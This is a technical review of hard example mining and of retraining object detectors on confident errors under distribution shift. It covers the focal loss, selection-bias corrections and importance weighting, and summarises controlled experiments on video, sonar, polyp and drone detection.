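Online hard example mining leaves the easy image regions out of each update. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, the detector computes the loss for about 4,000 regions from two images. Where regions overlap heavily, the algorithm keeps only the one with the highest loss, and it then updates the model on the 128 hardest that remain. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, this raised one network's mAP by 4.8 points over drawing background regions at random, and by 2.4 points over the usual rule of the time,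 which drew only background regions that partly overlapped an object.

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every region and changed the loss instead. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is *p* for an object and 1 − *p* for background. The focal loss is

$$\text{FL}(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t.$$

At γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the value that worked best in their experiments, an example with $p_t$ = 0.9 has one-hundredth of its former loss, while a misclassified example keeps at least a quarter. The signpost's loss falls only from 3.00 to 2.70. The pull on the logit becomes

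$$(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p_t-\gamma\,p_t\log p_t\bigr),$$

so the 100,000 easy regions now have a combined pull of 0.3 and the 50 confident errors one of 56. On the COCO benchmark, a detector trained with the focal loss reached an average precision of 36.0, against 32.8 for the best of several settings of online hard example mining.

Both methods protect recall by recalculating which examples are hard at every update and by including objects as well as background. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that if training neglects a class, the loss on that class rises until the algorithm selects its examples again. A feedback round that uses a selected set of confident false positives lacks both safeguards.

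Emphasizing large errors also makes wrong labels more harmful. Lin and colleagues describe the focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. If annotators overlook a pedestrian whom the model scores at 0.95, training treats that person as background and lowers the score as strongly as it does for the signpost. Both sets of experiments tested on images from the same benchmarks as the training images, so they support the gradient argument only for data similar to the training data.

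### How selection changes the objective

Under distribution shift, the quantity to minimise is the model's average loss in the conditions where it will work, the new-domain risk:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{new}}}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example. If a feedback round selects each new-domain example with probability *q*(*x*, *y*), training on the selected set minimises a different average:

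$$R_{\text{sel}}(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(x,y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(x,y)\bigr]}.$$

Weighting each selected example by 1/*q* cancels the selection probability *q* and restores the new-domain risk, but only if every example had some chance of selection. When engineers select only confident false positives, *q* is zero for every real object and for every background patch that the model correctly ignored, so no weighting can make up for their absence.

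The following invented example shows the effect. Suppose the model cannot tell examples apart in one region of feature space. In that region, the source data contain 20 objects and no background cases, while the new domain contains 70 objects and 30 background cases. Cross-entropy is lowest when the pulls *p* − *y* sum to zero, so the fitted score is the share of training examples in the region that are objects. The last two columns of the table count errors on a fresh 70 objects and 30 background cases, with a score threshold of 0.5.

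| Training data | Objects | Background | Fitted score | False alarms | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 30 | 0 |
| Source and the 30 false positives | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 | 70 |
| Source and 30 random examples (average) | 41 | 9 | 0.82 | 30 | 0 |
| Source and all 100 examples | 90 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 | 0 |

The true rate of objects in the new domain is 0.70. The selective round moves the score from 0.30 above this rate to 0.30 below it, replacing 30 false alarms with 70 missed objects. An engineer who counted only false alarms would judge the round a complete success, but it is an improvement only if a false alarm is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as harmful as a miss. The random control gives a score much closer to the true rate.

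None of the other runs removes the false alarms, because the model has no feature that separates signposts from pedestrians. If it could learn one, such as the straight edges of a signpost, retraining on the 30 false positives would correct the signposts' scores without changing the pedestrians' scores. The damage also depends on how many source objects are in the region. With 200 instead of 20, the selective round would give a score of 0.87.

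Someone had to check all 100 high-scoring boxes to find the 30 errors, and the 70 correct ones are usually then thrown away. Keeping them, labelled as objects, gives the 0.75 in the last row with no extra labelling. Selection then depends on the model's score, not on whether the score was right, so the proportion of objects among similar-looking examples stays the same.

### Correcting for selection

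Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for examples picked one at a time from a pool. If the pool has *N* examples, the budget is *M*, and the example picked at step *m* had probability $q_m$ of being the next pick, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

With a pool of 1,000 examples and a budget of 100 picks, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under uniform random choice gets a weight of 0.19, and one that was a tenth as likely gets 9.1. They proved that the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk, provided that every example left in the pool always has some chance of being picked. An engineer can meet that condition by making a small share of the picks at random.

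Fithian and Hastie worked out a correction that is closer to retraining on errors, because it lets the label influence selection. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, start with a pilot model whose scores are $\tilde p(x)$ and keep each labelled example with probability $|y-\tilde p(x)|$. That is the size of the gradient, so confident errors nearly always enter the sample and confident correct predictions occasionally do. Selection shifts the log-odds of the target at *x* by

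$$b(x) = \log\frac{1-\tilde p(x)}{\tilde p(x)},$$

and subtracting *b*(*x*) after training removes the shift.

Suppose the pilot scores the region above at 0.95. On average, the rule keeps 3.5 of the 70 objects and 28.5 of the 30 background cases, so a model fitted to this sample would score the region at 0.11. The log-odds of that score are −2.10, and subtracting *b*, which is −2.94, gives 0.85. This corresponds to a score of 0.70, the true rate. If the pilot score were exactly 1.0, the rule would keep no objects and the correction would fail.

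The method needs a label for every example in the pool, so it reduces computing time but not annotation work. It is also designed for logistic regression, in which the logit is a weighted sum of features. If a weighted sum is too simple for the data, the method finds the best available fit only when the pilot model is already close to it. A pilot trained on daylight data is unlikely to be close to the best fit for night data.

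Fithian and Hastie use an imaginary disease to show how badly a simpler correction can fail with such a model. Oatmeal raises the risk of the disease for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the model includes only a single effect of oatmeal for the whole population. Fitting the model to the whole population gives an estimate that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 4.0. Fitting it to equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives a factor of 0.44. The standard correction shifts every log-odds by the same amount, so it leaves that factor unchanged.

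Selection bias is not always harmful. Farquhar and colleagues found that removing it helped linear regression but could be useless or even harmful when training neural networks on little data, where the bias regularised the model and improved its results on new examples. However, their selection rules choose examples without seeing their labels, so their result gives little support to a round that uses labels to keep only false positives.

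### When weights lose their effect

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in the new domain to its probability in the training data. When a model is too small to fit every training example, the weights determine which errors it makes. A large network may fit them all, leaving no training errors for the weights to influence.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, weighting one class more heavily made the networks predict it more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared for most weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, about the same as the 78% among models that differed only in their random starting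 points.

Cross-entropy explains the result. It never quite reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. For an example with a large margin *m*, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight *w* changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 256 is thus equivalent to reducing the margin by 5.5, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly matters when they are in the hundreds. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally. When a linear model is trained on classes that a straight boundary can separate, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) points out that a weight of 3 is the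 same as including an example three times, and that copies do not move the widest-margin boundary. By the same reasoning, copying the selected set ten times may make little difference to a network trained until it fits everything.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/*m*. With 1/*m*, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin becomes. On tasks with distribution shift, their weighted loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

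Stopping training early also preserves the effect of weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it was improving evenly on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, training ends in the same place with or without weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on the same image collection.

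So weights can still help in a short retraining run. Byrd and Lipton note that engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the data, while the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops, which is unrelated to the shift. Changing the examples is more reliable. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the networks' predictions changed. An engineer worried about missed pedestrians at night should therefore add labelled pedestrians from night footage before trying heavier weights on those from daytime footage.

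A network that fits every training example would still be biased in the invented case, though it would not give the whole region a score of 0.40. Suppose it copies the label of the nearest training example, and that an example's position within the region is unrelated to its label. After the selective round, 60% of the training examples in the region are background, so the network would miss about 42 of the 70 new objects and still raise about 12 false alarms.

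### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that when almost any input *x* is multiplied by a growing number α, α*x* eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, the difference between the logits of two classes changes at a constant rate. If the difference is 0.1α − 2, for example, the network's confidence is 0.95 at α = 50 and 0.9997 at α = 100, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

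The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. Adding a selected set and retraining gives another ReLU network, so the theorem still applies, and no finite number of corrected errors can remove all the confident predictions far from the data. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, can't remove them either, because the difference between the logits still grows without limit.

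Hein and colleagues say, however, that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can multiply a photograph by 100. A signpost at night is also much closer to the training data than the inputs in the proof. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all inputs, but gives little indication of how many confident errors a detector will make on a dark street.

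Their attempted remedy shows that a model can respond correctly to each example in a selected set and still fail on slightly different ones. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. (A related method, outlier exposure, uses unrelated real images.) The network still made confident predictions on inputs close to the noise images, so they changed the procedure to find the input near each noise image with the most confident prediction and train on that input.

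### The cost of collecting rare failures

Even when each correction works, the remaining failures become harder to find. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from NVIDIA, model this as the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random coupons a person must draw to complete a set. A deployed model has *M* kinds of failure. Each round reveals one kind at random, and if it is still unfixed, engineers fix it with probability $p_R$. The expected number of rounds needed to fix them all is

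$$\frac{M}{p_R}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1M\right).$$

With 100 kinds of failure and fixes that always work, fixing every kind takes about 519 rounds. The first 50 kinds take about 69 rounds and the other 50 take about 450, including 100 for the last kind alone. If only half the fixes work, the total doubles. A real feedback round collects many errors at once, so a "round" here more naturally means a single encounter with an error.

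Measuring the time to fix every kind of failure may make the outlook seem worse than it is. In the same example, engineers fix 90 of the 100 kinds after about 226 encounters, which cuts the failure rate by 90%. The formula also assumes that all kinds are equally common. In practice some are much rarer, so they take longer to appear but cause fewer failures in the meantime. A kind that arises once in 10,000 encounters takes 10,000 encounters to appear on average, which may be acceptable for a photo library but not for a car, where one failure can kill someone.

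The assumption that each fix repairs one kind of failure matters more. Chang and colleagues compare this "reactive" strategy with a "proactive" one that sorts the failures into *K* groups with shared causes and tries to fix each group at once, with a lower probability of success $p_P$. Replacing *M* with *K* and $p_R$ with $p_P$ in the formula gives the time the proactive strategy takes. With 100 kinds in 10 groups, and success probabilities of 0.5 for single fixes and 0.25 for groups, the expected number falls from about 1,040 to 117. But in this comparison, only the proactive strategy can generalise. If retraining on signposts also corrects bollards and lamp posts, an ordinary feedback round has some of the same benefit. If the failures share no causes, *K* equals *M* and the proactive strategy is slower.

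The model also assumes that no fix undoes an earlier one. If retraining on signposts brings back an old error with parked bicycles, the formula underestimates the work, and the number of unfixed failures may never reach zero. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming equal frequencies and no forgetting makes their results optimistic. They support the argument with proofs and calculated curves, not with measurements from a retrained system.

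### Expectations for each kind of shift

In theory, a feedback round should help under covariate shift if the images contain enough information to separate targets from background, the model can learn to use that information, and the added data include real targets from the new conditions. The model's features must also preserve the information. If a daylight detector produces the same features for a lit signpost and a lit pedestrian, the share of people among inputs with those features can change at night, as in the invented region above, even though each image keeps its label.

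Under covariate shift, whether selection beats a random control depends largely on how rare the errors are. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade's face detector made a false detection in about one window in 18,000, so 1,000 random windows would usually have contained none. Selection adds less if the model is wrong on a fifth of the new data, because a random sample of 1,000 then contains about 200 errors and also includes correctly classified examples in roughly the same proportion as the new data.

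Engineers can correct a calibrated model for label shift without retraining it, because the change in class frequencies moves every log-odds by the same amount. The late-night street in the earlier example has a tenth as many people and the same signposts, so the odds that a detection is a person fall by a factor of ten. A score of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) should therefore become 0.66 (odds of 1.9 to 1). Retraining on selected false positives also lowers the scores, but by an amount that depends on how many the engineer happened to add. A random sample is more useful because engineers can estimate the new class frequencies from it.

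The theoretical case for retraining on confident errors is strongest under concept shift. A model that learned the old labelling rule well will apply it with high confidence, so examples of the new rule appear among its confident errors, and looking for uncertain predictions does little to find them. But the old labels can outweigh the new ones. In the earlier kick scooter example, suppose there are 200 source pictures labelled as pedestrians and 30 new ones labelled as riders. A model that cannot tell the two sets apart will give "rider" a score of 30/230, or 0.13, and keep making the same error.

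## Controlled experiments on image detection

A detection experiment can show whether seeking out confident errors helps under distribution shift only if it uses errors from data the model has not trained on, test images from conditions unlike those of the source data, and a random control. Most published experiments lack at least one of these, often the control.

A single random control may not be enough. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of ways to choose which wildlife data to label, calls repeated random runs the minimum standard for attributing a gain to the selection method. It reports that results for random sampling differ by as much as 13% between studies that use the same data and settings, and that under distribution shift a selection method can match random choice or do worse. The review covers active learning, but the same caution applies to a round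 of retraining on confident errors.

### Hard negatives from unlabelled video

Jin and colleagues wanted errors from new footage without paying anyone to find them. They put the false positive rate of a modern detector at about one per 1,000 images, so a person checking by hand would look through 1,000 images to find each one. Their program used the continuity of video instead:

1. Run the detector on every frame and keep the detections that score at least 0.8.
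2. For each one, search the neighbouring frames, up to five away, for the patch that looks most like it. The search covers the original box and a margin of 100 pixels.
3. Reject the match if its similarity to the original patch is below 0.5, because something may have passed in front of the object. (The measure is normalized cross-correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match.)
4. Compare the matched position with the detector's own boxes in the adjacent frames. If the highest IoU is below 0.2, the detection is a flicker and becomes a hard negative. Otherwise it counts as a real object.

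The program then kept only frames that contained at least one flicker and one steady detection.

This rule catches the error if the detector reports the signpost as a person in one frame and returns no box for it in the frames on either side. If the detector reports a person there steadily for four seconds, the rule adds the mistake to the training set as a correct label, and retraining reinforces it. Jin and colleagues claimed only that flickers are usually false, not that most false positives flicker.

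They checked samples of the flickers by hand. Of 511 face flickers, mined from sitcoms, a film and YouTube videos, 453 (89%) contained no face, 16 were real faces and 42 were ambiguous. Of 328 pedestrian flickers, mined from 40 driving and walking videos, 244 (74%) contained no person and 21 were ambiguous. The remaining 63 (19%) were presumably real people. If the sample was typical, the 14,967 frames in the pedestrian set included at least 2,800 real pedestrians marked as background.

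Jin and colleagues also reversed the rule to find missed objects. If the detector follows a person through a video but returns no box in one frame, the program fills in the missing box and adds that frame to the training set. Of the additions checked, 94% were correct for faces and 83% for pedestrians.

They first forced the detector to draw negative regions from the mined frames in every training step, but this did not improve results. They got better results by labeling the steady detections as objects and letting ordinary training treat everything else in the frame, including the flickers, as background. The table compares the retrained detectors with the original and with two controls. It shows the miss rate on pedestrians, where lower is better, and average precision on faces, where higher is better. The WIDER Face benchmark divides the faces into three levels of difficulty.

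| Run | Pedestrian miss rate | Easy faces | Medium faces | Hard faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 23.83% | 0.907 | 0.850 | 0.492 |
| Longer training on the old data | 22.4% | 0.910 | 0.852 | 0.493 |
| Flickers labelled as targets | Slightly below 23.83% | 0.829 | 0.790 | 0.434 |
| Flickers as hard negatives | 18.78% | 0.909 | 0.853 | 0.494 |
| Missed objects added | 19.44% | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.492 |
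| Flickers and missed objects | 18.72% | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.497 |

For pedestrians, longer training accounts for 1.4 points of the 5.1-point improvement from hard negatives. The other 3.6 points came from the new frames and their labels. Self-training on the same frames gained little, but that control tests the effect of correcting the labels, not the effect of choosing hard examples over random ones. A random control would have added 14,967 video frames with steady detections and no flickers. Two other results suggest that it might have done well. Adding missed objects, a different kind of correction, reduced the miss rate almost as much as the hard negatives did, and using both improved on the hard negatives alone by only 0.06 points. Both results would be expected if most of the benefit came from training on more street footage with mostly correct labels.

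Training the face detector with flickers labelled as background (hard negatives) gave scores within 0.001 of those from longer training on its old data at every level of difficulty. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance with one reported figure per run. Self-training, which labelled the flickers as faces, lowered the score by up to 0.078.

The benefit also depended on the detector. SDS-RCNN, a stronger pedestrian detector, improved only at settings that allow very few false positives, and its recall fell. Its lowest miss rate, 8.71%, came from using missed objects alone, and adding the hard negatives raised it to 9.12%. On faces, RetinaNet got slightly worse with the mined data. Jin and colleagues suggested that the focal loss used to train it had put extra weight on the wrong labels, as one would expect from its design. The method also raised average precision from 25.3 to 26.4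 for dogs and from 33.2 to 33.7 for trains.

Jin and colleagues tested their detector under distribution shift only on FDDB, whose 2,845 images and annotation style differ from those of WIDER Face. Training on hard negatives reduced false positives on FDDB, and adding missed faces raised recall, but neither consistently improved overall performance over the original detector. Jin and colleagues suspected that the large amount of video had moved the detector further from FDDB. The mined videos came from television and YouTube rather than from images like those in FDDB, so the experiment tested whether corrections from one new setting carry over to another. This is harder than correcting a detector with errors mined from the place where it will be used.

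Many of the face detector's errors came from a few sources: hands, ears, and the torso and chest. This may explain why retraining on false positives can help, since a modest selected set can cover most of the errors if they have so few causes.

### Adapting a detector to night and bad weather

*Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training* (RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, tested the running example of a pedestrian detector that has learned from clear daylight and has to work in other conditions. The source data were 12,477 labelled images from clear days in the BDD100K collection of driving scenes. The new-domain data were 100,001 unlabelled frames from 18,000 videos shot at night, at dusk, or in rain, snow, cloud or fog. The test set was 8,236 labelled images from those conditions. A second experiment moved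 a face detector from web photographs to blurred, low-resolution surveillance video.

Detections in the new footage served as labels if the detector's confidence passed a threshold of 0.8 for pedestrians or 0.5 for faces. A tracking program then linked detections across frames, added boxes where the detector had lost an object, and discarded tracks shorter than 10 frames as probable false alarms. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call the added boxes hard examples, but they mark objects the detector missed, not confident false positives. This kind of training treats unlabeled image regions as background, so a discarded false alarm could still serve as a negative example.

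They retrained each version five times. The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Labels from the new footage | Surveillance faces | Pedestrians in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 15.66 | 15.21 |
| Confident detections | 17.29 ± 0.85 | 26.16 ± 0.24 |
| Missed objects only | 11.73 ± 0.77 | 26.28 ± 0.35 |
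| Both, after tracking | 17.31 ± 0.60 | 27.11 ± 0.54 |
| Both, with softened labels | 20.65 ± 1.62 | 28.43 ± 0.51 |

Most of the pedestrian detector's improvement came from ordinary self-training. Training on its own confident detections, without correcting them, raised average precision by 10.95 points. Tracking added another 0.95 points, more than the spread between runs. For the face detector, self-training added 1.63 points and tracking added 0.02.

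Even the 0.95 points may not be due to the difficulty of the added boxes. In the same number of frames, the tracked set had 362,936 boxes and the set of confident detections had 205,336. Training on missed objects alone used 222,755 boxes and did about as well as training on confident detections, so each missed object helped about as much as each detected one. RoyChowdhury and colleagues did not run a version with an equal number of randomly chosen boxes. With faces, however, the tracked set reached the same precision with 61% fewer frames and 23% fewer boxes, so better labels may have made up for less data.

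Training on missed faces alone gave a worse detector than the original, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the drop to partial labelling. The same frames also contained faces that the detector had already found, but these were unlabelled, so training would have treated them as background. A high confidence threshold probably causes the same problem. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 for faces lowered average precision from 17.31 to 11.69. A frame in a selected set needs labels for all its objects, including the easy ones.

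Softening the labels helped more than adding the missed objects did. In the version shown in the last row, a missed object had the full label of 1, and a confident detection had the detector's original score as its label. A detection that had scored 0.83 therefore kept a target of 0.83. This keeps the detector close to its earlier scores on objects it already recognised, while it learns the ones it missed. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also tried a general formula that mixes the ordinary label *y* with a score *s*:

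$$\tilde y = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)\,y.$$

For a confident detection, *s* is the original score, and for a missed object, it is the confidence threshold. The best settings of λ gave 20.80 for faces and 28.59 for pedestrians, about the same as the version in the table. An alternative method trains the detector to produce features that do not reveal whether an image is old or new. It did slightly better on faces (22.18) and clearly worse on pedestrians (23.69).

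The experiment is good evidence that unlabelled footage from the new domain can improve a detector under a real distribution shift. It provides little evidence about confident false positives, because the researchers did not isolate them. Every detector they compared still did worse on night images than on the rest.

### A random control on sonar images

Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), a team from two Florida universities and the US Navy, ran the comparison that these video experiments lacked. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, they trained a model to decide whether a small patch of sonar image contains a man-made object. Rocks and sediment can have similar bright echoes and shadows, so they are natural candidates for hard negatives.

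Zimmerman and colleagues split data from 148 survey missions by location, with 106 missions for training, 16 for validation and 26 for testing, so that the test measured performance in new places. The training missions contained 336,298 patches, of which 2,791 showed a target. The test missions contained 67,083 patches and 431 targets.

The first of three stages adapted DINOv3, a large network trained on ordinary photographs, to sonar with labelled training patches. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The second stage scored all the training patches with the adapted model, selected the 5,000 clutter patches that looked most like targets, and continued training on these and every known target. The third stage, which tried to pull the targets closer together in the model's internal features, made no measurable difference.

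For the random control, they repeated the second stage with 5,000 clutter patches drawn at random. Both versions used the same targets, number of examples and training settings, and they ran each with three random seeds. The main measure was average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. They also counted false alarms at the threshold where each model found 85% of the test targets. The table shows 95% intervals over the three runs.

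| Model | Area under the curve | False alarms at 85% recall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 0.679 ± 0.027 | 643 ± 83 | 0.0116 |
| Mined negatives | 0.682 ± 0.007 | 675 ± 86 | 0.0030 |
| Random negatives | 0.686 ± 0.017 | 637 ± 203 | 0.0152 |

In a seed-by-seed comparison, mining hard examples changed the area by −0.0045 ± 0.0119 relative to random choice. The interval, from about −0.016 to +0.007, is consistent with a small benefit or a somewhat larger loss. It covers differences between training runs, but not which 26 missions happened to be in the test set. Neither version measurably improved on the first stage, in which training on labelled sonar data had raised the area from 0.300 to 0.679.

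Zimmerman and colleagues considered whether the model had too few trainable parameters to learn from the hard examples. They repeated the comparison with the last four blocks of the network unfrozen, which increased the trainable parameters from 12.6 million to 63 million. The difference between mined and random negatives was again −0.0045, with an interval of ± 0.0061.

A more likely explanation is that the hard examples were mined from the training set, where the first-stage model already separated targets from clutter with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 99.9%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter, so on average only about 330 of the 333,507 clutter patches outranked a given target. Most of the 5,000 mined patches were therefore probably not confident errors. The patches that would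 cause false alarms in a new location might have been quite different, but nobody had looked for them there. The null result applies to reusing hard examples from old data and does not show whether retraining on errors from new missions would have helped.

*ItColBERT* (2026) reports a similar outcome for an Italian text-search model whose hard negatives all came from a dataset it already handled well. The only significant gain was on test questions from that dataset, and any change on the benchmark from outside it was within the noise.

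Calibration was the exception in the sonar experiment. Calibration error was 0.0030 after training on mined negatives and 0.0152 after training on random ones. Targets made up 36% of the examples in both versions of the second stage but only 0.6% of the test patches, and training on too many targets tends to make scores too high. The mined negatives may have offset this by lowering the scores of target-like clutter. Since more than 99% of the test patches are clutter, the average error depends mainly on easy patches, and Zimmerman and colleagues give no interval for it. A lower calibration error would still be useful to an operator who reads the scores as probabilities, but it did not come with fewer false alarms at a fixed recall.

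The threshold was also a problem under this shift. When Zimmerman and colleagues set each model's threshold on the validation missions, recall on the test missions ranged from 0.773 to 0.926. With a single threshold, one adapted model found 69% of the targets recorded by one sonar platform and 91% of those recorded by another. These differences are far larger than any between mined and random negatives. Zimmerman and colleagues recommend calibrating for each survey when an operator has to guarantee a minimum recall.

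### Hard negatives compared with ordinary ones

Adding background images that were not chosen for difficulty can help a detector considerably. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), adding images without debris raised one river-debris detector's mAP from 0.306 to 0.402. For one class of debris, the share of missed objects also fell from 0.37 to 0.25. Results were best when these images made up 20% of the dataset. Above that, the detectors missed more objects, and at 30% and 40% false positives also rose again. A feedback round that adds only background images could therefore produce similar gains even if its selection rule contributed nothing.

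Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects with generated images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker*, worked on detectors for polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, to paint bowel lining without polyps into part of a real image. In one version it painted ordinary background. In the other, each step also nudged the picture towards something that an existing detector would call a polyp:

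$$\eta_t \leftarrow \eta_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\eta_t} L_{\text{det}}\bigr).$$

Here η is the change to the image at a given step, α sets its size, and $L_{\text{det}}$ is the loss the detector would have if the painted region contained a polyp. Lowering that loss makes the detector more confident in a false positive. The resulting images included folds, round openings and bright reflections, which often cause false alarms in real examinations.

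The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Kvasir is a public collection of 1,000 polyp images, and the hospital set contains 1,516.

| Detector and test set | No generated images | Ordinary backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, Kvasir | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| YOLO, hospital | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.891 |
| DETR, Kvasir | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.927 |
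| DETR, hospital | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |

In all four cases, misleading backgrounds helped several times as much as ordinary ones, and both precision and recall improved. This is the clearest advantage for hard negatives over ordinary ones among these detection experiments, but it is based on small counts. Zhou and colleagues tested on a random tenth of each collection, which for Kvasir means 100 images. If each has about one polyp, the precision figures for YOLO correspond to about five false positives with ordinary backgrounds and two with misleading ones. They report one result per setting, without repeated runs. Because they split the images at random, the training and test conditions were the same, with no deliberate distribution shift.

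The best setting produced patches that fooled the detector on Kvasir 89% of the time. A larger α raised this to 95%, but F1 dropped to 0.954 as the images became less realistic. Wrong labels did more harm. When the researchers used a generator that sometimes painted polyps by accident, and labelled everything it produced as background, the misleading examples from this generator reduced YOLO's F1 on Kvasir to 0.931, below that of the original detector.

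The result on real thermal video was less favourable. Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, trained a model to locate small drones and varied which drone-free frames it saw. They ranked these frames in each video by local contrast, or how far the most conspicuous spot stands out from its surroundings. Seven training sets used the easiest or hardest 25%, 50% or 75% of these frames, or all of them, and an eighth used a random half. They repeated frames so that each real training list had 15,596 drone-free frames in total.

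Son and colleagues measured the share of drone images in which the model placed its point within 16 pixels of the drone. The standard deviation of this share was 0.0162 across the seven versions and 0.0169 when the same version was retrained with different random seeds. Each version's figure is an average of three runs, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.010 across versions, and the choice of negatives may have had a small effect. But performance did not rise steadily with the difficulty of the negatives, and Son and colleagues concluded that small differences between versions did not show that any of them was preferable.

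This is weak evidence against mining confident errors, for two reasons. First, contrast is a property of the image, and the model does not necessarily get high-contrast frames wrong. Second, the measure uses only frames that contain a drone, so it would not show a reduction in false alarms, which is the usual purpose of hard negatives.

In the same experiments, the number of videos the labels came from had a much larger effect. When Son and colleagues spread 2,756 labels over 65 videos, the model located the drone in 53% of the validation images. When they concentrated almost the same number of labels in 7 to 11 videos, it located the drone in only 24% to 32%. A selection rule that draws most of its errors from a few scenes could therefore lose far more from the lack of variety than it gains from the difficulty of those errors.

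Training on artificial hard negatives can also improve a model mostly on those artificial examples. *PERSIST* (2026) concerns software that finds the cuts between shots in a video. One detector was trained on rendered events that resemble cuts but aren't. On natural footage, with recall held equal, this training reduced false positives from 2,665 to 2,447, or 8%. A different detector design, which used none of these examples, reduced them to 2,147. On rendered events, the first detector did better because it had trained on events of that kind. Choosing a detector by its results on the type of error used in training would therefore have led to the worse choice for natural footage.

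### Gains over several rounds

Large improvements from one round to the next appear in work that has no random control. In *Sequential Hard Mining*, Lafarge and Koelzer (2025) describe a contest entry for finding dividing cells, a sign of how fast a cancer is growing, in images of tumour tissue. In the first round, they drew equal numbers of training examples from each class. After that, they ran the best model over the training data and made misclassified examples more likely to be drawn and the rest less likely. Training therefore drew both missed cells and false alarms more often, which avoids the one-sidedness of adding only false positives.

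On held-out images from the training collection, F1 rose from 0.561 in the first round to 0.813 in the second and 0.818 in the third. In a related task, separating normal from abnormal cell divisions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) rose from 0.718 to 0.846 in two rounds. The sharp first increase fits the theory for rare errors. The researchers drew candidate negatives from a grid with a point every 16 pixels, so most negatives were easy and a random sample would have contained few useful ones.

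But Lafarge and Koelzer did not train a second round with the original sampling odds. They also trained several models per round and used the validation images to choose the best one and set its thresholds, which raised the reported scores. On the contest's hidden preliminary test, the model for abnormal divisions reached a balanced accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.793 for the organisers' baseline, a much smaller lead than the gain between rounds would suggest. As in the sonar work, the errors came from data that the model had already trained on.

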